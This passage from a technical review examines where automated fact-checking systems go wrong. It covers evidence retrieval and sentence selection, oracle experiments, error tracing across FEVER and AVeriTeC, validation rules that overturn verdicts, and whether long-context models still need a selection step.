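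GPT-4 also selected more evidence, averaging 5.07 pieces compared with 3.16 in the human selections, so its explanations had more chances to fail. If each piece had the same independent chance of passing, the larger number alone would lower the share of fully correct explanations from 31% to about 15%. The observed share was 9%, which still suggests that machine selection is worse, but by much less than the gap between 31% and 9% implies.

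The study also gives a reason to be cautious about using NLI models to judge citations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with the human annotators was 0.65, while two NLI models, one of them a version of DeBERTa, scored 0.34 and 0.29. Xing and colleagues attribute the low scores to the NLI models seeing each sentence of the explanation without its context. This is less of a problem for WSP, which compares the citation with the complete claim, but a short citation can still lack context.

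## Where in the process wrong verdicts arise

Poor evidence can lower a system's score in two ways. It can make the verdict wrong, as when a verifier answers NEI to the Rodney King claim because it never receives the sentence about Los Angeles County. Or the verdict can be correct but earn no credit because the scoring rule also requires the right evidence. Better selection would raise the score in both cases but change the verdict only in the first.

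The FEVER baseline shows how large the second effect can be. Thorne and colleagues' system correctly labeled 50.91% of the test claims, but only 31.87% when supported and refuted labels also needed correct evidence to count. The verdicts were the same in both counts, so the whole 19-point difference comes from the scoring rule.

The AVeriTeC score has a similar requirement, as does AVerImaTeC, a related competition for claims that combine text and images. In AVerImaTeC, a correct verdict counts only if the evidence score is at least 0.3. Ullrich and Drchal (2026) report in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* that their third-placed system's weak evidence score "propagates further to the verdict and justification scores". The evidence score was weak partly because of formatting. On the development set, the system scored 0.27 for evidence and 0.31 for verdicts when it submitted answers without their questions,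 and 0.33 and 0.39 when the questions were added. The program adds the questions after the language model has given its verdict, so the verdict score probably rose because more verdicts passed the evidence threshold, not because the verdicts improved.

### Accuracy with and without the evidence

To find out how missing evidence affects the verdicts themselves, researchers can compare label accuracy on claims with and without complete evidence. Let *r* be the share of claims whose complete evidence reaches the verifier, *a* the accuracy on those claims, and *b* the accuracy on the rest. Then

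accuracy = *r* · *a* + (1 − *r*) · *b*

The formula covers only claims that have reference evidence. FEVER's NEI claims have none, so their accuracy needs a separate calculation.

Suppose *r* is 0.8, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.4. Accuracy is then 0.72 + 0.08, or 0.80. Out of 100 claims, the verifier gets 8 of the 80 with complete evidence wrong and 12 of the 20 without it, so 60% of the errors occur where evidence is missing. But missing evidence may not have caused all 12 of those errors. If the verifier were also 90% accurate on those 20 claims once it had their evidence, it would still get 2 wrong, so a perfect search would correct 10 errors and leave 10.

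Supplying the missing evidence might even correct no verdicts. The values of *a* and *b* come from different claims, and claims with easily found evidence may also be easier to judge. "Akshay Kumar is an actor" names its subject and needs one sentence of evidence, while the claim about Acme's founder needs three passages and some reasoning to connect them. A verifier might judge 80 easy claims with 90% accuracy and 20 hard ones with 40% accuracy, whatever evidence it reads. If the search finds evidence only for the easy claims, *a* and *b* are again 0.9 and 0.4, but supplying the missing evidence would not improve the verifier's accuracy.

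Showing that missing evidence causes wrong verdicts requires testing the same claims with and without that evidence. Atanasova and colleagues did this by trimming evidence, and Shah by altering it, but they chose the changes themselves, so their results don't show how many errors come from evidence that real searches miss.

### Replacing retrieved evidence with reference evidence

An oracle experiment replaces part of a system with the correct answers from the annotations, to see how well the rest could do. Thorne and colleagues ran several in 2018. They first assumed a perfect verifier, which is right on every NEI claim and on every other claim for which it receives the complete evidence. This sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 in the formula.

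| Text passed to the verifier | Supported and refuted claims with complete evidence (%) | Accuracy with a perfect verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 page | 25.31 | 50.21 |
| 5 pages | 55.30 | 70.20 |
| 10 pages | 65.86 | 77.24 |
| 100 pages | 86.59 | 91.06 |
| 5 sentences from 5 pages | 44.22 | 62.81 |

With five pages, this ideal system loses 30 points in the page search and another 7 when the pages are cut to five sentences. Judging by these figures from Thorne and colleagues, finding the right pages seems to have been harder than selecting sentences from them. They concluded that selecting the evidence sentences was the hardest part of the task, but they may have meant both steps together.

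They also did the reverse and gave their real verifier the reference evidence. Its accuracy was 80.82%, compared with 52.09% on the sentences the system had found. Both figures cover the same development claims, so the evidence accounts for the 29-point gap. A second version of the verifier did better with reference evidence (88.00%) but slightly worse in the full system (50.37%). Its training had paired NEI claims with random Wikipedia sentences, so it learned to associate unrelated text with NEI. Real searches return text on the claim's topic, which it often misclassified as support or refutation.

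A manual review of 961 failures on the test set also found more failures in the search than in the verifier. The system had found no correct evidence in 560 cases, while in 133 it had suitable evidence but the verifier misjudged it. However, in 274 of the 961 cases the system gave the correct label and failed only the evidence requirement, so the review overstates how often poor searches led to wrong verdicts.

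Usmanova and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with two Llama 3.1 models and four datasets, including ClimateFEVER, which pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages. Annotated evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. The table shows the results for the larger model. The last column adds the gain to the accuracy with BM25 evidence. It is approximate because the paper describes the replaced documents as coming from a TF-IDF search.

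| Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy with retrieved evidence (%) | Gain from annotated evidence (points) | Approximate accuracy with annotated evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 70.8 | 14 | 85 |
| SciFact | 47.3 | 18 | 65 |
| ClimateCheck | 34.5 | 15 | 50 |
| ClimateFEVER | 44.2 | 22 | 66 |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Annotated evidence produced large gains, but on three of the four datasets it left many more errors than it corrected. On ClimateCheck, even with those corrections, the model would score slightly below the 53.9% it reached with no evidence. Some of the remaining errors may be disputes about labels. When two annotators relabelled a sample of errors, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

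Reference evidence can also be wrong or incomplete. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) gave AVeriTeC's reference evidence to a system built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its verdicts were correct on 78% of 500 claims, with NEI and conflicting evidence merged into one label. They then removed 57 claims for which they judged the dataset's evidence outdated or incomplete, and accuracy rose to 88%. This rise would be expected if the system had been wrong on all 57, since 390 correct verdicts are 78% of 500 and 88% of 443.

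To find these 57 claims, they looked for cases where three language models, using newer evidence from Google, all disagreed with the dataset's label. One of their examples is doubtful. The dataset labels as supported a claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks don't effectively protect the public from coronavirus. The models labeled it false because officials later reversed their advice. A reversal doesn't change what someone said earlier, so this looks more like a model error than a dataset error.

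### Following the evidence for 293 claims

A system's final accuracy doesn't show where each error began. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues saved the evidence at every step for 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. A Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters gave all the verdicts in the main experiment. The researchers checked each claim against two kinds of evidence store:

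- **Small stores** held only evidence that the annotators had recorded. There were 46 passages for the FEVER claims, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim.
- **Full collections** held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own archive of web pages, with about 550,000 passages on average.

Because the stores were small, a single search combining keywords and embeddings found all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Nearly all remaining errors therefore had to come from later steps. The next table sorts the errors on those 228 claims by the first step at which part of the reference evidence was missing. A software failure is usually a reply in the wrong format.

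| What happened to the reference evidence | Errors, small stores | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but cut by selection | 2 | 3 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| All selected, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The verifier had the complete evidence in 90% of the errors in the small stores, but in only 22% of those in the full collections. Selection removed needed evidence in very few cases, though a system that passed fewer than eight passages to the verifier would probably lose more.

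### Labor Day and other lost verdicts

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have done for the country's prosperity. The search found the annotated sentence, which says that the holiday does honour workers' contributions. The model classified the claim as refuted in its written reasoning and marked the passage as refuting, but it output "supported" as the final verdict. The program then checked for a supporting passage, found none, and changed the verdict to NEI.

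The verdict was wrong even though the search had found the right evidence and the model had understood it. This claim would count as a success in an evidence score and a failure in an accuracy score, but neither score would show that the error came after both of those steps.

Wrong abstentions like this were the largest group of errors in the small stores. Thirty-four claims with a supported or refuted label ended as NEI, and 33 of them had complete reference evidence. The model abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which the program replaced with NEI. Five of those 18 followed the Labor Day pattern, in which the model's reasoning reached the correct label but its verdict field contradicted it.

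When the model itself abstained, it often required stronger proof than the annotators did. It did not infer that a film described as science fiction was not horror, or that "started living" meant "was born". On four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence showed that the story came from satire or fabricated news, but the model answered that this did not settle whether the event had happened. On another four, it skipped a final step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage.

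Some of these abstentions are defensible, since a film can belong to two genres. The satire cases are harder to defend, because professional fact-checkers often refute a claim by showing where it came from. Pavlíček and colleagues used the language model Claude to propose these categories, and no human independently checked them. The split between the model's own 15 abstentions and the program's 18 changes comes directly from the saved replies.

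### Rules that overturn verdicts

The program changes a verdict to NEI if it fails any of four checks:

- **Matching passage.** A supported or refuted verdict needs at least one passage that the model has marked the same way, with a confidence of at least 0.6.
- **Coverage.** For a supported verdict, the model must report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- **Conflict.** If the model marks some passages as supporting and others as refuting, its verdict must be "conflicting evidence". That verdict also requires passages on both sides.
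- **Attribution.** If the claim contains a phrase such as "said", "announced" or "according to", a second call to the model checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when.

These checks are meant to stop the system from giving verdicts it can't justify. The table shows how they changed verdicts after a single search in the small stores. A change is harmful if it replaces a correct verdict and beneficial if it produces one. The coverage check changed no verdicts in this test.

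| Check | Verdicts changed to NEI | Harmful | Beneficial | No effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

On AVeriTeC, the checks lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a system would get by always answering "refuted". Always answering "refuted" gets every claim with another label wrong, so its accuracy averaged over the four labels is 25%, compared with 57.6% for the system. The checks made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims, adding one correct verdict on FEVER and none on FEVER 2.0.

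The attribution check caused most of the errors, partly because it is triggered by words on a list. One claim was that officials had declared the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, as of 11 March 2020. The model correctly refuted it using a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the check, which rejected the verdict. Another claim, about the share of revenue that goes to Nigerian states, triggered the check because the program treated "states" as a verb.

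Better triggers would be easy to write, and the program could also make better use of contradictory replies. In all five cases like the Labor Day one, taking the verdict from the model's assessments of the passages would have given the correct label. Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend removing the checks, because a verdict with no passage behind it is of little use to a reader. They recommend recording the verdict before and after validation, because without that record the six lost points would have looked like excessive caution by the model.

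### Ten models with the same evidence

To test whether these problems were specific to one model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models, ranging from 9 to 122 billion parameters, the same evidence for each of the 293 claims. Accuracy after validation ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, 60% to 80% on FEVER 2.0 and 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, and no model was best on all three.

Every model turned some supported or refuted claims into NEI, from 17 to 82 out of 215, and the 9-billion-parameter model from the main experiment had the fewest. Across all ten models there were 476 such cases. The models abstained in 391, and the checks caused the other 85. At least seven models abstained on the same 26 claims, 15 of which came from AVeriTeC.

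Eight of the ten models sometimes made the same kind of mistake as in the Labor Day case, giving a verdict that contradicted all their confident assessments of the passages. This happened 27 times, and in 19 of those cases the assessments pointed to the correct label.

The checks did harm 57 times and helped 22 times, but the effect varied by model, from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen. The model that lost fifteen often gave a "supported" verdict and reported low coverage in the same reply, so the coverage check rejected many of its verdicts. This comparison used an earlier prompt and did not include the attribution check.

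Pavlíček and colleagues did not trace the reference evidence in this comparison. The stores contained only annotated evidence, so most selections were probably complete, but some of the shared abstentions could be correct because the selected evidence was incomplete.

### What changed in the full collections

With the same model and limits, accuracy after a single search was 17 to 29 points lower in the full collections. It fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER, from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC. Missed evidence explains almost none of the loss on Wikipedia.

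For 127 of the 128 Wikipedia claims with reference evidence, the evidence selected from the small stores included a complete reference set. With the full collection, that number fell to 109, but the model still gave the right verdict on 101 of the 128 claims each time. In the formula, *r* fell from 0.99 to 0.85 while accuracy stayed at 0.79. Other Wikipedia sentences may have supplied the same facts, since FEVER's annotators left out many valid ones. Some answers may also have come from the model's training.

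The loss came from the NEI claims instead. On FEVER, the model got 24 of 34 right with the small store and only 6 with the full one. On FEVER 2.0, it got 25 of 31 right with the small store and 8 with the full one. Of the 51 errors on these claims with the full store, 48 were verdicts of supported or refuted, and three were software failures.

The small stores had made NEI easy to recognise. For 39 of the 65 NEI claims, the store contained nothing on the subject, and the system got only one of those wrong. For the other 26, the store contained evidence for a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. The full Wikipedia has text on nearly every subject, so the search always returns something that looks relevant. It might be best to select no sentences for NEI claims, but the system passes along the closest passages it finds.

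Distractors are therefore a likely cause, but some of the labels could be wrong, like those volunteers found after the 2018 FEVER competition. Nobody has checked whether the 48 verdicts in this experiment were based on good evidence.

### The missing AVeriTeC pages

On AVeriTeC, the system got 42 of the 66 refuted claims right with the small stores and 20 with the full collections. Its results on supported claims fell less, from 17 to 14 out of 21. But size wasn't the only difference between the two conditions, since the small stores gave the model the annotators' answers, which sometimes state the fact-checker's conclusion, while the full collections required it to work from the text of web pages.

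The definition of complete evidence also changed. In the small stores, evidence was complete if all the annotators' answers reached the model, which happened for 99 of the 100 claims. In the full collections, it was complete if at least one passage from every page the annotators had cited reached the model. This happened for 6 of the 99 claims that cite a page, and even those passages might not contain the relevant facts. The fall from 99 to 6 therefore does not measure how much evidence the search lost.

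The 37 errors listed as "not in the store" are especially easy to misread as caused by missing pages. They all involve AVeriTeC claims with at least one cited page missing from the archive. But the system got 23 of the 60 such claims right (38%), slightly better than the 13 of 39 (33%) it got right when every cited page was in the archive.

The results are similar when each group is compared with its own accuracy in the small stores. Accuracy fell by 25 points on the claims with a missing page and by 33 points on the others. The two groups contain different claims, so the missing pages may still have done harm, but they can't explain the whole loss. Of the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive, the model received every cited page for only six.

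Validation made the verdicts worse here too. In the full collections, it replaced 14 correct AVeriTeC verdicts with NEI and produced only one correct verdict.

### The effect of searching again

If the first search misses evidence, a second one might find it. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with more elaborate procedures, including the gate, which asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient; the ledger, which plans questions in advance; and the tool agent, which chooses its own searches. In the full collections, the single search took about one language model call per claim, the gate 2 to 3, the ledger about 5 and the agent 8 to 11.

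They ran the comparison twice because identical requests had sometimes received different verdicts. When they repeated the single search on the full collections, the evidence was the same for 292 of the 293 claims, but 32 verdicts changed. The software had reloaded the model about a hundred times an hour in the original comparison. Loading it once in the rerun made the replies more consistent.

| Change in accuracy compared with a single search (points) | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
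|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, first run | +3.0 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Gate, rerun | +1.0 | +4.3 | +1.0 |
| Ledger, first run | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Ledger, rerun | 0.0 | −2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tool agent, first run | +4.0 | −5.4 | +6.0 |
| Tool agent, rerun | +6.0 | −3.2 | +7.0 |

The gate's gain on FEVER 2.0 in the rerun is the only gain with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. Across all three datasets, the gate in that run corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, while the ledger corrected 21 and made 19 wrong. The ledger changed the evidence for about four claims in five, but most of those changes did not supply a complete evidence set where one was missing.

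The agent's results on FEVER and AVeriTeC look more promising, but the agent delivered complete reference evidence less often than the single search. In the first run, many of its extra correct verdicts were on claims labelled NEI or conflicting. For example, it got 12 of FEVER's 34 NEI claims right, while the single search got 6. This could mean that its selections contained fewer misleading passages, or that they led the model to abstain more often.

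In a larger test on 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent showed no advantage over the single search. The agent was right on 54.2% of claims and the single search on 55.7%, and the confidence interval for the agent's difference runs from 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better. The agent used nearly nine calls per claim. There was no equivalent test for AVeriTeC, where the agent's gain had been largest.

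In the small stores, extra searches could add little because the first one had already found nearly everything. The dependency controller, which inserts each answer into the next query, still lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points. It often failed to reply in the required format, and the researchers counted those claims as wrong even though the model went on to give a verdict. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether planning a chain of searches helps.

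Repeated search helps more in some other settings. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) reports that question answering improves reliably with up to about three searches. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts (unlike most FEVER claims), OpenAI's o4-mini answered 70% correctly with one search and 86% with two. On AVeriTeC, Usmanova and colleagues found that an agent that could search repeatedly did better than a single search but far worse than a model given the annotated evidence.

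### What the study can and cannot show

The main experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues used one small model, compressed to run on local hardware, and about 100 claims per dataset. With so few claims, a difference between two procedures can be distinguished from chance only if one gets roughly 8 to 12 more claims right than the other, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from repeated search. A larger model might also plan its searches better. The ten-model comparison did not test this, because it covered only how models judge evidence.

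The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the accuracies may not hold for new claims. They don't know whether this made the results better or worse. The 714 additional claims avoid the problem, but they come only from Wikipedia.

The error table shows where reference evidence went missing, but not how many errors better retrieval would correct. Even when the model receives all the evidence the annotators recorded, that evidence may not prove the label. If some of it is missing, the model may still have what it needs, because other passages may contain the same facts.

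The full collections are also closed archives. The experiment did not include live web search, pages published after the claim, or text written to mislead a search engine.

### A comparison with question answering

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, tested causation more directly, using question answering. Their system is given the titles of 10 or 20 paragraphs, reads up to six of the paragraphs, and answers from those. They tested it with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, which produced 6,000 answers.

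Of these answers, 2,758 did not match the reference answer. The system had missed at least one required paragraph in 1,248 of those cases (45%) and had read all the required paragraphs in the other 1,510. The proportion with missing evidence ranged from 8% to 68%, depending on the dataset and model.

Diehl and Lim then added the missing paragraphs for the same 1,248 questions and asked for the answers again. This corrected 335 answers, or 27%. Asking again with unchanged evidence corrected only 17, so nearly all of the improvement came from the added paragraphs. The 335 corrected answers account for only 12% of all the errors. Counting all 1,248 errors as search errors because evidence was missing would have overstated the benefit of a perfect search nearly fourfold.

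These percentages do not apply directly to fact-checking. Every question had an answer, so the system never had to recognise an NEI claim, which was the main difficulty for the Qwen model with the full Wikipedia. A verifier that lacks the evidence can also guess the right label from three or four options, while a question-answering model can rarely guess a name or date. The scoring also counted some correct answers as errors because their wording differed from the reference, which probably inflates the number of errors made with complete evidence.

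The method would still work for fact-checking. In 31 of the errors that Pavlíček and colleagues recorded with the full collections, reference evidence was in the store but did not reach the model. Adding that evidence to the existing selection and changing nothing else would show how many of those verdicts it corrects. Their comparison of small and full stores is close to this test, but it also changes the surrounding passages and, for AVeriTeC, the form of the evidence.

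Diehl and Lim also let the models decide whether to read up to two more paragraphs for any of the 6,000 questions. This corrected 211 wrong answers but made 83 correct ones wrong, and it required 37% more model calls. When the models asked to read more, the system had missed a required paragraph in nearly half of the cases and had already read everything it needed in the rest.

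## Whether a separate selection step is still needed

Pavlíček and colleagues traced 90 errors in the full collections, and in only three had sentence selection removed evidence that the search had found. Although selection did little harm there, it may not help much either, and some developers now give the verifier long passages or whole documents instead. The argument for dropping selection is that current models can read whole documents, that selection discards context no later step can recover, and that a capable verifier ignores irrelevant text.

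### Whole documents and whole stores

A single web page now fits in a language model's input. The average page in the 2025 AVeriTeC store has 4,227 tokens, according to Akhtar and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, accepts 200,000 tokens per request, enough for about 47 average pages. But the store for a single claim has about 593 readable pages, so some part of the system still has to choose among them.

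*ChunkRank* (2026) tested whether splitting documents helps in question answering. Haiku 4.5 read each document either whole or in pieces, and when it read pieces, the first answer it produced was final. Splitting brought no benefit when the document fitted into the model's input. Reading the whole document worked better on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. However, those documents average only about 1,300 tokens, and the researchers cut them into 256-token pieces to test this weakness of splitting. Splitting remains necessary for models that accept between 512 and 32,000 tokens, including many that people run on their own hardware.

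Selecting evidence can also reduce cost and noise. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) checks statements by AI research agents against their sources. The researchers considered comparing every statement with every full text too expensive and too sensitive to noise, so their program selects five chunks of 15 sentences instead.

A model that reads everything still has to find the relevant parts. *UNREAL* (2026) describes retrieval and long-context reading as the same operation, except that a retriever selects text before the model starts to write and a long-context model selects it internally while writing. Without a separate selection step, readers therefore cannot inspect the selection. *UNREAL* instead proposes that one model explicitly rank the evidence, using its own internal representations.

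### The CTU system and HerO 2

The winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, built at the Czech Technical University (CTU), comes closest to reading whole documents. It divides the store into passages of up to 2,048 characters and retrieves the 40 closest to the claim. It keeps ten of these and adds the text before and after each one. The verifier, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, reads up to 60,000 characters, or about 33 pages.

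So the CTU system does select evidence, only in larger units than sentences. At four characters per token, its input is about 0.6% of the average store. It chooses the ten passages with maximal marginal relevance, a method that favours passages unlike those it has already chosen. With the settings in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, each remaining passage receives

score = 0.75 × similarity to the claim − 0.25 × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

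Suppose the system has chosen a passage about falling US emissions. A near copy has a similarity of 0.90 to the claim and 0.95 to the chosen passage, so it scores 0.44. A passage about the rise in 2018 has a similarity of 0.80 to the claim and 0.60 to the chosen passage, so it scores 0.45 and comes next. Ranking by similarity to the claim alone would have put the near copy ahead of it.

HerO 2, the second-placed system from team HUMANE, summarises documents instead. An 8-billion-parameter model prepares the text, and a 32-billion-parameter model produces the verdict. Yoon and colleagues trained the larger model for the task and had to compress it to four bits per parameter because the rules limited every system to one GPU with 23 GB of memory and an average of one minute per claim.

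The table gives the test results from Akhtar and colleagues. The evidence score is the recall of reference facts. The last two rows give the CTU system's results after the organisers replaced its language model.

| System | What the verdict model reads | Verdict model | Evidence score | AVeriTeC score | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Ten long passages | Qwen3 14B | 0.477 | 0.332 | 54 |
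| HUMANE (HerO 2) | Ten answers based on summaries | Qwen3 32B, compressed | 0.430 | 0.271 | 29 |
| Baseline | Selected sentences | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.336 | 0.202 | 34 |
| CTU with GPT-4o | Ten long passages | GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.269 | not reported |
| CTU with GPT-4o mini | Ten long passages | GPT-4o mini | 0.481 | 0.318 | not reported |

Ullrich and Drchal attribute their result mainly to the amount of text the model reads. They vary the language model in their experiments but not the length of its input, so they do not test this explanation. Changing the model to GPT-4o lowered the score by 6.3 points, slightly more than the 6.1-point gap between the top two systems, CTU and HUMANE. The organisers had not adapted the prompts to GPT-4o, and Ullrich and Drchal found little difference between it and Qwen3 on the development set. Still, the choice of model can affect the score as much as all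 the differences between the top two systems combined.

CTU also searches with the claim itself, while HerO 2 searches with a hypothetical fact-checking article. CTU adds worked examples to its prompt, and HerO 2 relies on a specially trained verdict model. The baseline's weak result may be due as much to its older verifier as to its short evidence. When Yoon and colleagues changed only the verdict model in their own system, accuracy on the development set was 58.8% with Llama 3.1 8B, 67.4% with Qwen3 8B and 69.2% with the compressed 32-billion-parameter model.

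The running times are not fully comparable either. Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning before each CTU verdict. This barely changed the score in development, so the system could probably skip it and run faster. HUMANE lists summarising among the preparations for meeting the time limit, so the 29 seconds may not include it.

### Recovering lost context

Selection loses context permanently only if the system discards the rest of the page. CTU stores each passage with its neighbours to keep that context, and earlier systems added page titles or surrounding sentences.

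Another remedy is to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) collected 49,718 source links from 13,106 PolitiFact articles and had language models rewrite the sentences that contained them. The model sees the whole article, so it might turn "He took office in 2019" into a sentence saying that Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019. In a search across articles, the rewritten sentences raised mean reciprocal rank by up to 30% relative to the originals. Giving models the extracted evidence also raised the F1 of their verdicts by 10 to 20 points over a baseline. However, the evidence came from finished fact-checks, and ordinary web pages are less likely to contain such well-chosen sentences.

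Rewriting can also add mistakes. The score that Sahitaj and colleagues use for faithfulness is the average of

probability that the new sentence entails the original × (1 − share of its words found in the original)

The second factor rewards added context. But a sentence that wrongly gave the date as March 2019 would still entail that someone took office in 2019, so it could score as well as the correct version. The researchers also examined rewritten sentences by hand and judged them faithful.

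A system can compare a claim with text of several lengths instead of just one. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides a document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks and uses an NLI model to compare each claim with every chunk. The largest chunk preserves connections between distant passages, while the smallest make a single fact easier to detect. This takes at most 31 comparisons per claim, however long the document is.

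Keeping more context does not always make the evidence easier to use. In development tests by Yoon and colleagues, three whole documents had an evidence score of 0.37, about the same as ten single sentences. Summarising those three documents raised the score to 0.483. A faithful summary cannot add facts missing from the document, so the language model that scored the evidence probably missed facts in the full text or did not receive all of it. Summarising five documents raised the score only from 0.487 to 0.510, and summarising ten lowered it. The tests measured evidence scores, not verdicts, but a verifier reading long documents could miss the same facts.

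### Ignoring irrelevant text

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* directly tests whether verifiers ignore irrelevant text. The researchers placed the annotated evidence for each claim inside text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and tried the evidence in eleven positions. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end.

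The table shows results on FEVEROUS, a later set of Wikipedia claims, with the evidence exactly in the middle. The claims are split equally between two labels, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Claim only (%) | Evidence only (%) | Middle, best length (%) | Middle, worst length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 82 | 63 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 82 | 83 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 82 | 83 | 76 |

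Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a measure that makes such results easier to compare. It gives the share of the benefit from isolated evidence that remains in another condition:

share recovered = (score in that condition − score without evidence) ÷ (score with isolated evidence − score without evidence)

At its worst length, Qwen3-32B recovered two-thirds of the benefit, or (76 − 64) ÷ (82 − 64). Llama 3.1 70B recovered 45%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is −50% because it did worse with the buried evidence than with no evidence.

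Newer and larger models thus come closer to ignoring irrelevant text, but not on every dataset. On ClimateFEVER, Qwen3-32B was right on 82% of claims without evidence and 85% with the evidence alone. When the evidence was four-fifths of the way through the input, accuracy fell to between 70% and 77%, depending on the input's length. Facts about llamas should also be much easier to ignore than a misleading sentence about the claim's subject.

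Even a much stronger model can do badly with poor evidence. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 using the same prompt with no evidence, evidence from a TF-IDF search, and annotated evidence. Its accuracy was 81.0%, 38.1% and 87.3%, respectively, on 63 AVeriTeC claims, and 69.1%, 60.0% and 70.9% on 55 ClimateCheck claims. As in their tests of smaller models, sensible abstentions may account for some of the drop in accuracy with TF-IDF evidence. The experiment also does not show how well Opus would ignore the same irrelevant text if it had the right evidence too.

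Xia compared full texts with retrieved passages as inputs for question answering, using five open models. In artificial tests, the models used evidence less well when it was part of a long input than when they received it alone. But on realistic questions that combine several facts, the full text worked better than the retrieved passages. Better retrieval narrowed some of the gaps but did not reverse the result, probably because the full text contains every necessary passage, while a search can miss one.

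Whether to select therefore depends on which loss is larger. Suppose a verifier is right on 90% of claims with a short, complete selection, 40% with an incomplete one and 80% with the full documents. If *r* is the share of claims with a complete selection, selecting is better when

0.9*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) > 0.8

which means that *r* must be above 0.8. A verifier that handles long documents better raises this threshold, and a selector that misses less evidence is more likely to meet it.

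### Abstracts and passages from full papers

Scientific papers allow a natural comparison between a short extract, the abstract, and the full text. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Each model first read only the abstract. In the full-text condition, a model that answered NEI could then read up to two passages of 5,000 tokens from the paper.

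| Model | Abstract only (micro-F1) | Abstract, then passages (micro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 | 82.4 |

With only 91 test claims, these differences are small. The abstract scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 90 and the passage scores to whole numbers out of 91, so GPT-4 apparently got 74 claims right both times. GPT-5.4 got about five more right with passages. It was the most cautious model in earlier tests, answering NEI for a third of the supported claims when it read only abstracts, so it had the most room to improve with further evidence.

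Sadeghi and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing passages, using GPT-5.4 to judge the abstracts and GPT-4 to judge the passages in both cases. The system scored 86.7 when it chose passages by embedding similarity and 83.3 when a language model picked line ranges from the paper. The gap is about three claims, and the language model may not have seen some of the evidence because it received a truncated paper. Neither condition gave the verifier a complete paper, so the experiment supports adding passages when an abstract is insufficient but does not show whether selecting them is better than reading the whole paper.

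### What a person needs to check a verdict

Even if a verifier could read 33 pages without error, selecting evidence would still be useful because a person would not want to read them all to check one verdict.

In the user study by Alt and colleagues, the five students each judged 20 claims with the ranked list, which they could extend one sentence at a time, and 20 with the fixed selection, for a total of 100 decisions in each condition.

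| | Ranked list | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |

When the students decided, they were right in 94 of 95 cases with the list and 74 of 77 with the fixed selection. The list therefore helped mainly by letting them decide more often, and the option to ask for more evidence may explain part of this.

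The gap of 20 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance if all the decisions were independent. But they came from only five people, so one student's habits could affect a fifth of the results. All five were volunteers from the researchers' own institution, and professional fact-checkers might behave differently. The study shows that people can often reach the right verdict from two or three well-ordered sentences, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much other readers would benefit.

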